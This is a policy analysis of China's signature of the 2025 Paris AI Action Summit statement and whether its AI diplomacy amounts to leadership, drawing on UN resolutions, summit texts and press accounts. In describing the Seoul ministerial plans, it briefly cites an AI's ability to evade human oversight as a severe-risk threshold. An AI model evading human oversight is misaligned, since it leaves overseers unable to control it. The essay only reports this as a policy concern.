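# China's signature of the Paris AI summit statement and its claim to lead AI governance

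## China's AI diplomacy before the Paris summit

AI governance means the rules, standards and institutions through which states and others try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. In February 2025 governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series, and issued a non-binding statement. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. According to China Daily (2025), China sent Zhang Guoqing to the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative. Chinese officials and state media presented the signature as evidence of responsible multilateral leadership, while many Western analysts doubted that the signature or China's earlier proposals had much substance.

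### What it would mean to lead

A country can lead by being ahead of others or by getting them to pursue a common goal. In *Rethinking leadership*, the political scientist Robyn Eckersley offers three criteria for the second kind of leadership in negotiations among many states, summarized here as authorship, commitment and following. Authorship means that the state had outsized influence on the text, which an observer can check by tracing provisions back to its proposals. Commitment means that the state served the common purpose as well as its own interests. Eckersley looks first for public statements and a flexible negotiating strategy that reaches out to all parties, and then for signs of good faith, such as credible action at home or money for poorer countries. Because statements are easy to make in non-binding AI texts, it is more telling whether the state took on anything new or demanding.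 Following means that other states adopted its proposals or joined its bodies without being coerced.

Eckersley applied the criteria to the talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. The US had a strong claim to authorship because in 2013 it had formally proposed that each country set its own emissions contribution, an idea that became the core of the agreement. China spent most of the talks defending a strict legal division between developed and developing countries, which the final text dropped, and Eckersley classes it as mainly a "defensive co-operator". China did share the lead with the US at times, and it announced a fund of ¥20 billion (about $3.1 billion) for climate cooperation with other developing countries.

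She found that China's climate performance at home was better than America's, but that the US led more in the negotiations. The same distinction applies to AI. China regulated AI early, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Those rules put it ahead in domestic law, but they are not evidence that other countries followed its lead.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

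China's main statement of its aims is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), described it as a set of "blueprints" for international discussion and rule-making. Five days after the announcement, China's ambassador to the UN sent the initiative to the Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

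The text that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is short. After a general preamble come eleven suggestions, every one of which begins "We should" or "We must". Many would be at home in any Western document: fairness, privacy, ethical review, tests graded by level of risk, AI that "always remains under human control". Others are more distinctively Chinese:

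- **Sovereignty.** Suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. China opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order".
- **Exclusive groups.** All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and opposes disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".
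- **The UN.** Developing countries should have a greater voice, and China supports discussions within the UN framework about setting up an international institution to govern AI.

The Initiative does not commit China or anyone else to a date, a sum of money, reporting or inspections. It states that "efforts should be made" to aid poorer countries and that China supports discussions on the new institution. China made more specific proposals in later documents, including a July 2025 action plan, but continued to use the Initiative alongside them. China (2025) submitted it again in November 2025, when a UN commission on science and technology gathered contributions on AI.

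Early Western criticism focused more on China's motives than on the Initiative's vagueness. Shortly after the launch, Sihao Huang argued in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that the Initiative combined safety language with a defence of Chinese interests. He traced that defence through earlier Chinese statements. A November 2022 position paper on AI ethics was mostly indistinguishable from an American one, but it also denounced "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". In July 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs". Both statements were aimed at the American export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. The piece's editor added that the Initiative's call for open-source AI was awkward, since China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, a site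 where developers share open models.

Later research supports this reading. In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) list access to computing power and fear of isolation from the world economy among the main drivers of Chinese AI diplomacy. They also report that Chinese scholars believe the West stigmatises China and has been an unwilling partner, and that many recommend turning to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

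China answers the charge of self-interest by saying that developing countries had been left out while rich ones wrote the rules. Fu Cong, its UN ambassador in 2024, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" and said that the AI gap between North and South was widening. The complaint has a factual basis, since three of the 28 countries at the first AI summit in 2023 were African. Huang conceded that many Western efforts focused on rich, AI-producing countries, and he urged democracies to offer poorer countries safe access to the technology.

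On Eckersley's account, mixed motives do not rule out leadership, because a leader need not be altruistic, only able to fold its own aims into a purpose that others accept. The lack of commitments is the more serious weakness, although it may have been useful to Beijing. Tugendhat (2025), in *China's Global Initiatives Are Worth Taking Seriously*, argues that such initiatives are hard to define or measure, and that this is part of their appeal because governments with different hopes can endorse the same text and China can later claim successes under its name. Endorsements gathered this way are little evidence that the endorsers would accept anything specific.

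### Which texts China signed

Between 2021 and the end of 2024 China had to decide on several international AI texts, all of them non-binding.

| Date | Text | Led by | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | UNESCO | Accepted |
| 2023 | "Call to action" on military AI, The Hague | Netherlands | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | Signed |
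| March 2024 | UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | United States | Co-sponsored, late |
| May 2024 | Joint declaration on AI and global governance | France and China | Co-author |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | South Korea and United Kingdom | Stayed out |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on capacity building | China | Led |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint for action" on military AI, Seoul | South Korea and co-hosts | Stayed out |

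China's signature at Bletchley Park, two weeks after the Initiative's launch, drew the most notice. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and lists China among the 28 countries represented, along with the European Union. The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reports that Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, said at the summit that Beijing was ready to help build an international governance framework. Signing mattered diplomatically because it put Beijing and Washington behind one description of the danger. The commitments were modest: the signatories resolved to study the risks together and to build "respective risk-based policies", which could differ according to national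 circumstances. That qualification suited China, but it suits most governments, so it is weak evidence that China influenced the drafting.

Six months later, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, ministers went further. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and an ability to evade human oversight. They also planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines together, through national AI safety institutes or similar bodies. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China's own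 Initiative had called for risk-based testing and lasting human control seven months earlier.

China's approach to military AI was similar. About 60 nations, including China, endorsed a modest "call to action" in The Hague in 2023. A follow-up document in September 2024 set out more detailed guidelines on risk assessment and human control over the use of force, but China declined to endorse it, as DW reported in *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, 61 countries endorsed the document and 30, including China, did not. Two months earlier, Fu had voiced broad support for taking military AI to the General Assembly, and China was taking part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

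The simplest reading of this record is that China signed statements of principle but refused texts that moved towards shared procedures. Both refused texts came from meetings that US partners ran outside the UN, so venue could instead explain the refusals, but China signed at Bletchley and The Hague, which were also run that way. Two refusals are a small sample, and Beijing's reasons may have differed between them. The record does show that China could sign a general text without changing its practices. The clearest example is the 2021 UNESCO recommendation, which called for an end to mass surveillance. As Huang pointed out, complying with it would have meant banning practices that China kept up.

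### The two UN resolutions of 2024

China's best claim to authorship of an international AI text before Paris is the resolution on capacity building that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. It concerned helping poorer countries develop and use AI through training, equipment, data and funds. More than 140 states sponsored it, including the United States. *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, credited China with a "pivotal role in driving international AI collaboration". The leadership claim was thus circulating seven months before China signed the Paris statement.

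The US had brought an AI resolution to the General Assembly first. The Assembly adopted its text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote on 21 March (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). Fifty-five governments sponsored the draft of 11 March, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), but China was not one of them. It joined "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The resolution had 123 co-sponsors by the time it was adopted.

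Fu called the American resolution "more general" and said his own focused on capacity building. The larger difference is in the safeguards for building and running AI. The American text calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also lists many safeguards, including testing before deployment, incident reporting by outsiders, labels on AI-generated content and protection of personal data. The Chinese-led text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), has far less on safeguards and far more on finance, training, joint laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms".

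The wording of the Chinese-led resolution only partly supports the claim to Chinese authorship. Its operative part opens with a resolve to bridge AI and other digital divides, in the same words as the American draft, and it reuses much of the American definition of trustworthy AI. *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, says the resolution embodies the core principles of the Global AI Governance Initiative. It does embody those on development and equal opportunity, but it omits the Initiative's principle of sovereignty, its attack on exclusive groups and its proposal for an institution to govern AI. It also refers repeatedly to human rights, a term absent from the Initiative. China appears to have dropped its more contentious points, or never proposed them, in return for broad support, a compromise consistent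 with leading the negotiations.

One of China's interests did survive in the resolution, which calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of adoption, Fu brought up a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips, and said it did not foster such an environment (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

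The Chinese resolution's 140 sponsors, more than the American resolution had, are real evidence that other states follow China's lead, but sponsoring it required nothing of them. Its commitments are also weak. It encourages states to increase funding but gives no figures, and the only task with a date, a report on the needs of developing countries, falls to the Secretary-General "within existing resources". Bloomberg judged the resolution "largely symbolic". Later that week the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which again paired the promotion of AI with safety, controllability and fairness.

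### The agreement with France

The ten-point declaration on AI that Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued during Xi's state visit to France in May 2024 drew less notice but bears more directly on the Paris summit. Kankanews printed it in full as *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024). The two leaders agreed on AI in the public interest, work at UN level, linguistic diversity and help for developing countries. China Daily's English summary, *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024), pairs a concern of each side in the phrase "respect for sovereignty and fundamental rights". In the sixth point, they welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, and China said it was willing to take part in the 2025 summit in France and help prepare it.

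That gave China a possible way to influence the drafting nine months ahead, but it does not show that China used it. France also had its own reasons to want a summit less concerned with frontier risks. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) describes a French government commission that largely dismissed those risks as hype and saw an American reporting rule for computing providers as an attempt to slow foreign AI development. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018. France and China therefore already wanted similar things on several points, and France could have written a summit text that China liked without any Chinese influence.

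## What the Paris statement said and who signed it

On 11 February 2025, France and India, the co-chairs of the AI Action Summit, issued its closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The text has six numbered paragraphs, fills about two pages and creates no legal duties. The European Commission had told EU governments beforehand that the statement would be a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, so signing it did not commit China on the military questions on which it had held back in Seoul.

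### The text, paragraph by paragraph

In the opening paragraph, the signatories tie the summit to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and favour open AI models. They allow for national differences by stating that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" and that open models must comply with each country's own rules. In the second paragraph, they call for AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and for urgent help for developing countries to build AI capacity.

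The third paragraph is the longest. It acknowledges earlier work by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. China's Global AI Governance Initiative is not on that list, although the reference to General Assembly resolutions presumably covers the Chinese-led one of July 2024. Six priorities follow:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
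- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without concentrated markets;
- uses of AI that benefit workers and labour markets;
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet";
- closer international cooperation on governance.

Three actions are meant to deliver them. The most substantial is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which is to support shared data, computing power, audits and training. A footnote names nine founding countries, not including China. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) put the initial funding of the resulting partnership, Current AI, at $400 million, from the French government, Google, Salesforce, two American foundations and others. The other two actions are more modest. On energy, the signatories had held a discussion and welcomed an observatory of AI's power use, to be run with the International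 Energy Agency. On jobs, they saw a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The fourth paragraph covers governance and human rights, the fifth covers safety, and the sixth covers coming events, including the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of the verbs in these paragraphs do not commit signatories to any action.

| Subject | The signatories' wording | What it asks of a signatory |
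|---|---|---|
| Public-interest platform | Founding members "have launched" it | Nothing, unless it is a founder |
| Energy | "have discussed" the issues | Nothing further |
| Jobs | "recognize the need" for shared knowledge | No specific task |
| Human rights | "underline the need for a global reflection" | To discuss them |
| Other governance forums | "take notes" of their work | Nothing |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" both | To help set up two bodies already agreed at the UN |
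| Bletchley and Seoul summits | "commend" their role, "note" the voluntary commitments | Nothing |
| Information integrity, transparency | "will keep addressing", "continue the work" | To carry on as before |

The statement's clearest promise concerns the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, where governments would meet, and its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact, so this promise committed the signatories to nothing new. The statement sets no budget, reporting duty or deadline.

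The statement mentions human rights several times, but no signatory undertakes to change a law or practice, so the references may not be awkward for Beijing. The strongest passage lists human rights law, humanitarian law, gender equality and consumer protection as topics for the "global reflection". In *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025), Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique says that the signatories "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

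### How little there was on safety

The three-sentence paragraph headed "Trust and Safety" praises the earlier summits and names only one risk, to information integrity (roughly, the reliability of what people read and see). The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the statement, pointed out that the thresholds had disappeared and that no plan for developing them had replaced them. China had not joined the Seoul ministerial text, and in Paris it could commend the Seoul meetings without accepting anything ministers had agreed there.

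The omission was deliberate, at least on the French side. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit's preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the shift from existential threats to sustainability, human rights and the future of work. Others thought the text failed even on those subjects. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the statement offered no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harms.

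The drafting history helps to explain why the statement is bland. The leaked draft, dated 30 January, is almost word for word the final text issued twelve days later. According to the Council of the European Union, EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the final version incorporated their comments. Axios reported that the Biden administration had also contributed. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) describes successive drafts that became less ambitious on human rights, jobs, the environment and governance, and gave the UN more prominence and the OECD less.

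That last shift suited China, which belongs to the UN but not the OECD. It also suited India, Brazil and the African signatories, and none of these accounts attributes it to Beijing. The accounts identify European and American contributions, but Chinese diplomats may well have commented on drafts too, since participants normally do.

### How many signed

The final list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It appears on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada and in the French version of the statement, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Press figures vary. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, and AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes the figure of 61 to the Élysée, the French presidency.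 Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* gives 62 signatories.

Reported totals differ mainly for two reasons. First, some counts treat the two regional bodies as countries, giving 60 instead of 58. Second, the list was still changing. Reuters reported that the Élysée said more countries could sign in the hours after the event, and the Élysée's press service released an early English version with errors. That version numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it names only 57, the figure Tasioulas and colleagues used. It also lists 15 organisations, some of them private, including the consumer group BEUC and the AI company Hugging Face. No count of the final list gives 61. Most likely, the Élysée announced a provisional total and newspapers kept it.

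Even at 58 countries, the Paris statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration (28) or the Seoul ministerial statement (27). *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Seoul only 11 signatories, but that figure is for a separate leaders' declaration. Paris also drew a wider range of countries. Seven African countries signed, compared with three at Bletchley, and Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Uruguay were among the newcomers.

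However, a good deal of the growth in signatories came from Europe. All 27 EU members are listed individually, making up nearly half the list, and the EU is listed as well. France also invited far more people than Britain had. According to CSIS, Britain capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. A large summit with an undemanding statement will attract many signatories whatever the statement's merits.

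Six countries on the list that the UK government published for Bletchley are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that several Bletchley countries besides the United Kingdom and the United States had refused to sign. The lists do not show whether a missing country's government objected or simply never got round to signing.

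### Why Britain refused

On the day, the British government gave its reasons for not signing, and it repeated them five months later. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question in the House of Lords, wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not rejecting the event or its environmental theme.

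Many observers doubted that this fully explained the refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government would disagree with. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the refusal partly to alignment with Washington. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the Americans stayed out, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". Downing Street denied following the US. The Financial Times' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* quoted a person close to the government who called the wording "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of the official complaint.

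Britain's official reason matches the document, which has nothing on national security and very little on how governance would work in practice. It also fits Britain's decision, within days, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The reason is therefore credible as one motive, though Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington.

### Why the United States refused

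Washington offered no formal explanation for not signing, so the best official guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists four aims: keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making AI's growth good for workers.

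Vance attacked the EU's laws on online content and data protection by name. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, arguing that partnering with such suppliers "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took this warning to refer to China.

Little of Vance's speech bears directly on the statement, which regulates nothing. Tasioulas and colleagues compared the two and found common ground on market concentration and jobs. They thought the two were more likely to conflict over sustainability, given Vance's emphasis on AI's energy needs, and over the statement's call for AI to be inclusive and follow international frameworks.

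Press reports suggest the same. An official from a signatory country who attended the talks told the Financial Times that language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Times' *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reports that the US had pushed to remove the "inclusive and sustainable" wording. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites another Times report that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentions the UN and the environment but not existential risk, which the 30 January draft didn't mention either.

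These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they agree with one another and fit the administration's wider hostility to multilateral bodies. They describe a US objection to the text's content, and none suggests that the US refused because China was signing.

### Too weak to sign

A third objection came from people who wanted stronger governance. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Davies that "this weakness led countries not to sign". His explanation partly fits Britain's stated reasons but not the American ones, since Washington reportedly wanted parts of the text removed.

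Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* dislikes the focus on extreme risks, but argues that the US and Britain missed an opportunity by not signing, because signing would have helped to push speculative risks to the margins. Some participating governments also seem to have thought little of the summits' results. European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end.

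A country could therefore stay out whether it wanted less international governance of AI or more, so the two refusals are not evidence about China or any other signatory. The contrast with the US made China's signature more conspicuous, but China would have signed the same text, with the same duties and concessions, if the US and UK had signed too. If the refusals did show that the signatories were responsible leaders, they would show it equally of Monaco, Kazakhstan and the other 55. Distinguishing one signatory from the rest requires evidence of what that country proposed during the drafting, what it gave up and what it did afterwards.

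## How China presented its signature, and the doubts about it

Chinese officials began making their case before the summit opened. On 7 February 2025 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, announced that Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing would attend, and said this highlighted China's "responsible approach as a major AI power". *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*, in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, quoted Lin's answer and noted Zhang's seniority. Zhang sat on the Communist Party's Politburo and was Xi's special representative, a title the vice-minister sent to Bletchley did not have.

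Zhang's rank is good evidence that Beijing took the summit seriously, and his portfolio is a clue to what it wanted there. He oversaw industry, information technology and workplace safety, and on tours of Chinese factories he had mostly urged people to use AI in manufacturing.

### What officials claimed

Zhang told the summit on 10 February that China had always taken part in AI governance "with a highly responsible attitude" and that Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had contributed "China's wisdom", according to *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua. He called for AI for good, more cooperation on innovation, wider sharing of the benefits and better global governance. Xinhua reported no new money, programme or rule. The most concrete item it reported was an invitation to a developers' conference in Shanghai later that month.

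Another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave the official account of the signature two days later. He said that signing "shows our positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI", according to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025). A reporter from AFP then asked about the American refusal to sign and about Vance's remarks on authoritarian regimes. Guo replied that China took AI safety seriously, had helped developing countries, and opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and stretching the concept of national security too far, but he did not criticise the refusal.

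Lin, Zhang and Guo described China as responsible, constructive and helpful to poorer countries, but none of them said that signing the statement made China the leader of AI governance.

### What state media and commentators added

Chinese state media put more emphasis on the contrast with Washington. *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, opens with China's signature, then reports the American refusal but omits the British one. China Daily's editorial *AI needs global consensus on its governance* calls the absence of the United States and Britain regrettable and says the American absence could be "a dangerous driver of bifurcation in AI development". It describes China's own stance as "clear and consistent".

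Cao (2025) made the most ambitious argument in *China pursues AI to benefit all*, also in China Daily, writing that Xi's Initiative now had "greater relevance" because the United States had stayed out of the pledge. Cao credited this to unnamed analysts, and neither of the two commentators named in the article makes the argument. Yasir Habib Khan, who heads a research institute in Pakistan, praised China for representing developing countries. Andy Mok of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, praised DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap open model had startled the industry in January.

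The argument is weak in any case, because an American refusal may leave room for someone else's proposal but gives other governments no new reason to adopt it. The other 57 countries also signed a text that does not mention the Initiative. Cao reported Guo as saying that the signature demonstrated China's "commitment", where the ministry's English version has "positive attitude". This may only be a difference in translation, but "commitment" is the stronger claim.

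Others linked the refusal to American power. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that hegemony was still the main barrier to advancing AI and that a "hegemonic mentality" was disrupting joint efforts, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences, says FM on Vance's remarks* (2025). Xinhua's commentary *Collaboration, consensus key to inclusive AI* (2025) was less blunt about the United States but made a bolder claim for China, saying its approach "could serve as an inspiration for the rest of the world". It cited more than 38,000 generative AI patent applications between 2014 and 2023 and over 4,500 AI companies. Those figures show that China has a large AI industry, but they have no bearing on whether other governments follow its ideas about rules.

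*AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025), a comment in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, instead described the summit as partly a contest for leadership among the United States, the EU and France, and said that China "sees benefiting humanity as its standpoint". This is also a leadership claim, since it depends on China being the one large power with a common purpose in mind. It is close to what Eckersley looks for, so it needs the same evidence of good faith that she asked for in the climate talks.

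### Guo's account beside the text

Guo's briefing is worth checking closely, because he made specific claims about what the summit had said of China.

| What Guo said | What the statement contains |
|---|---|
| The summit "spoke highly of" China's effort to get the UN capacity-building resolution adopted | The signatories are "acknowledging" General Assembly resolutions, with no resolution or country named |
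| The summit mentioned the 2025 World AI Conference, hosted by China, "as an AI milestone" | The conference is one of four "next AI milestones" |
| Participants praised China's progress, principles and initiatives on AI | No praise for any country's AI policy |
| Xi's Initiative contributed a Chinese solution (Guo was summarising Zhang's speech) | No mention of the Initiative |

He was right about the conference. The AI Action Summit statement listed it as an upcoming opportunity "to follow up on our commitments", which gave a Chinese event some standing in the summit process. The statement gave the same standing to a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand and the AI for Good summit.

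Guo's claim about the UN resolution does not accurately describe the statement. "Acknowledging" is a neutral word, and the phrase covers both the American-led resolution of March 2024 and the Chinese-led one of July. The best evidence for Guo's version is that the signatories also stressed the urgency of helping developing countries with "artificial intelligence capacity-building", the subject of China's resolution. But this supports the cause without praising China's part in it.

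Guo may not have meant that the praise was in the text. In the ministry's English, "the Summit" released the document, "spoke highly" of China's effort and mentioned the conference. Most listeners would assume the praise is in the document, as the mention of the conference is. But "the Summit" could also mean the people there, and delegates may well have complimented China in speeches or private meetings. If so, the claim could be true of the event but still give a wrong impression of what 58 countries signed.

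Guo did not mention that China was not among the founders of the public-interest AI platform. Part of the platform's purpose is capacity building, the field in which China most wants recognition, and five of the nine founders are developing countries: Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. China may have had reasons to stay out, or France may not have invited it. Either way, China signed the statement without joining the one project through which a signatory could have done something practical immediately.

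### How outsiders read the signature

Some observers outside China saw ambition in its decision to sign. Ambassador Paul Meyer, an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation, wrote in *The Paris AI Summit: The cleavages over global governance made apparent* that the American and British absence made China's signature stand out, "suggesting that it saw an opportunity to assert leadership" on AI governance in the future. He was inferring a motive from the contrast and did not argue that China was already leading. He also noted that Pakistan, Egypt and Iran were missing from the signatories. All three have close ties with Beijing, so China's example was evidently not enough to get them to sign, although there is no sign that China tried to persuade them.

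Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) took the more limited view that China was showing "signs of cooperation".

The delegation's conduct fits the limited view better. A participant who attended several side events wrote in Geopolitechs that the Chinese government delegation was "quite low-key" despite Zhang's rank. Some Chinese attendees were shocked to hear Vance attack European regulation, because many had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety. A few thought the split might lead to closer work between China and the EU, but most were sceptical. If officials were also surprised, Beijing probably did not plan its signature around a Western split, and commentators built the leadership story afterwards.

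The same writer described a fear that gets little attention in the official statements. The delegation believed that the United States had long tried to isolate China in AI governance, and that under Biden it had used the network of AI safety institutes to set common Western testing methods without China. Some Chinese experts worried that China would feel forced to build a rival system. Signing in Paris was an easy way for China to stay in a process that included Europe, regardless of the effect on its image.

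The statement requires so little that critics could easily say China gave up little by signing it, though none of these observers did. CGTN repeated the phrase "human rights-based" without qualification, and China Daily's editors quoted the passage on protecting human rights and gender equality. State media would probably have handled this language more carefully if Beijing had seen it as a concession that required anything of China.

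### The China AI Safety and Development Association

At a side event to the Paris summit, Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up to study and test advanced models. The fullest account, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews.

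They trace the idea to Chinese scientists and former officials who had worried about catastrophic risks for years and wanted a Chinese body after Britain and the United States announced theirs in 2023. Through 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be seeking the role. The result was a coalition whose members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry.

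Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, made China's case in public. At a Tony Blair Institute forum on 10 February, someone asked her why China had no AI safety institute. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she replied that China had set up a network "with government support" that was equivalent to other countries' institutes, and that a network allowed everyone to take part. She also defended open-source AI against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's worry that bad actors could misuse it, arguing that openness helps people find flaws. She was gloomier about relations with the United States, and blamed American efforts to block China's technology for "poisoning the atmosphere". In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), she similarly offered China's experience as a source of "valuable insights"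 on balancing progress with safety.

The association can speak for China in talks with foreign safety institutes, and its members can advise the government. Some members already test models, including to see whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of that work is sometimes unclear. The association itself did not test models. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, while the British institute had begun with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. The association's website was only in English. Geopolitechs' writer called it "not even a concrete organization" because it had no secretariat or executive body.

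The association's launch document is far more specific about danger than the Paris statement. The association called for scientific agreement on red lines, for the means to curb dangerous models, and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". These thresholds resemble those in the Seoul ministerial text, which China had not joined. The Chinese version of the launch document is weaker because it calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The association's name also puts safety first in English but development first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an effort to stress safety abroad while keeping development as the main focus at home.

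The association therefore only partly answers the charge of no substance. It gave foreign institutes a contact outside the UN, although China usually prefers to work through the UN. It also took up catastrophic risk just as France and India were launching institutes that did not mention loss of control over advanced AI. But it could not require Chinese developers to do anything, and Singer and colleagues thought the government backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

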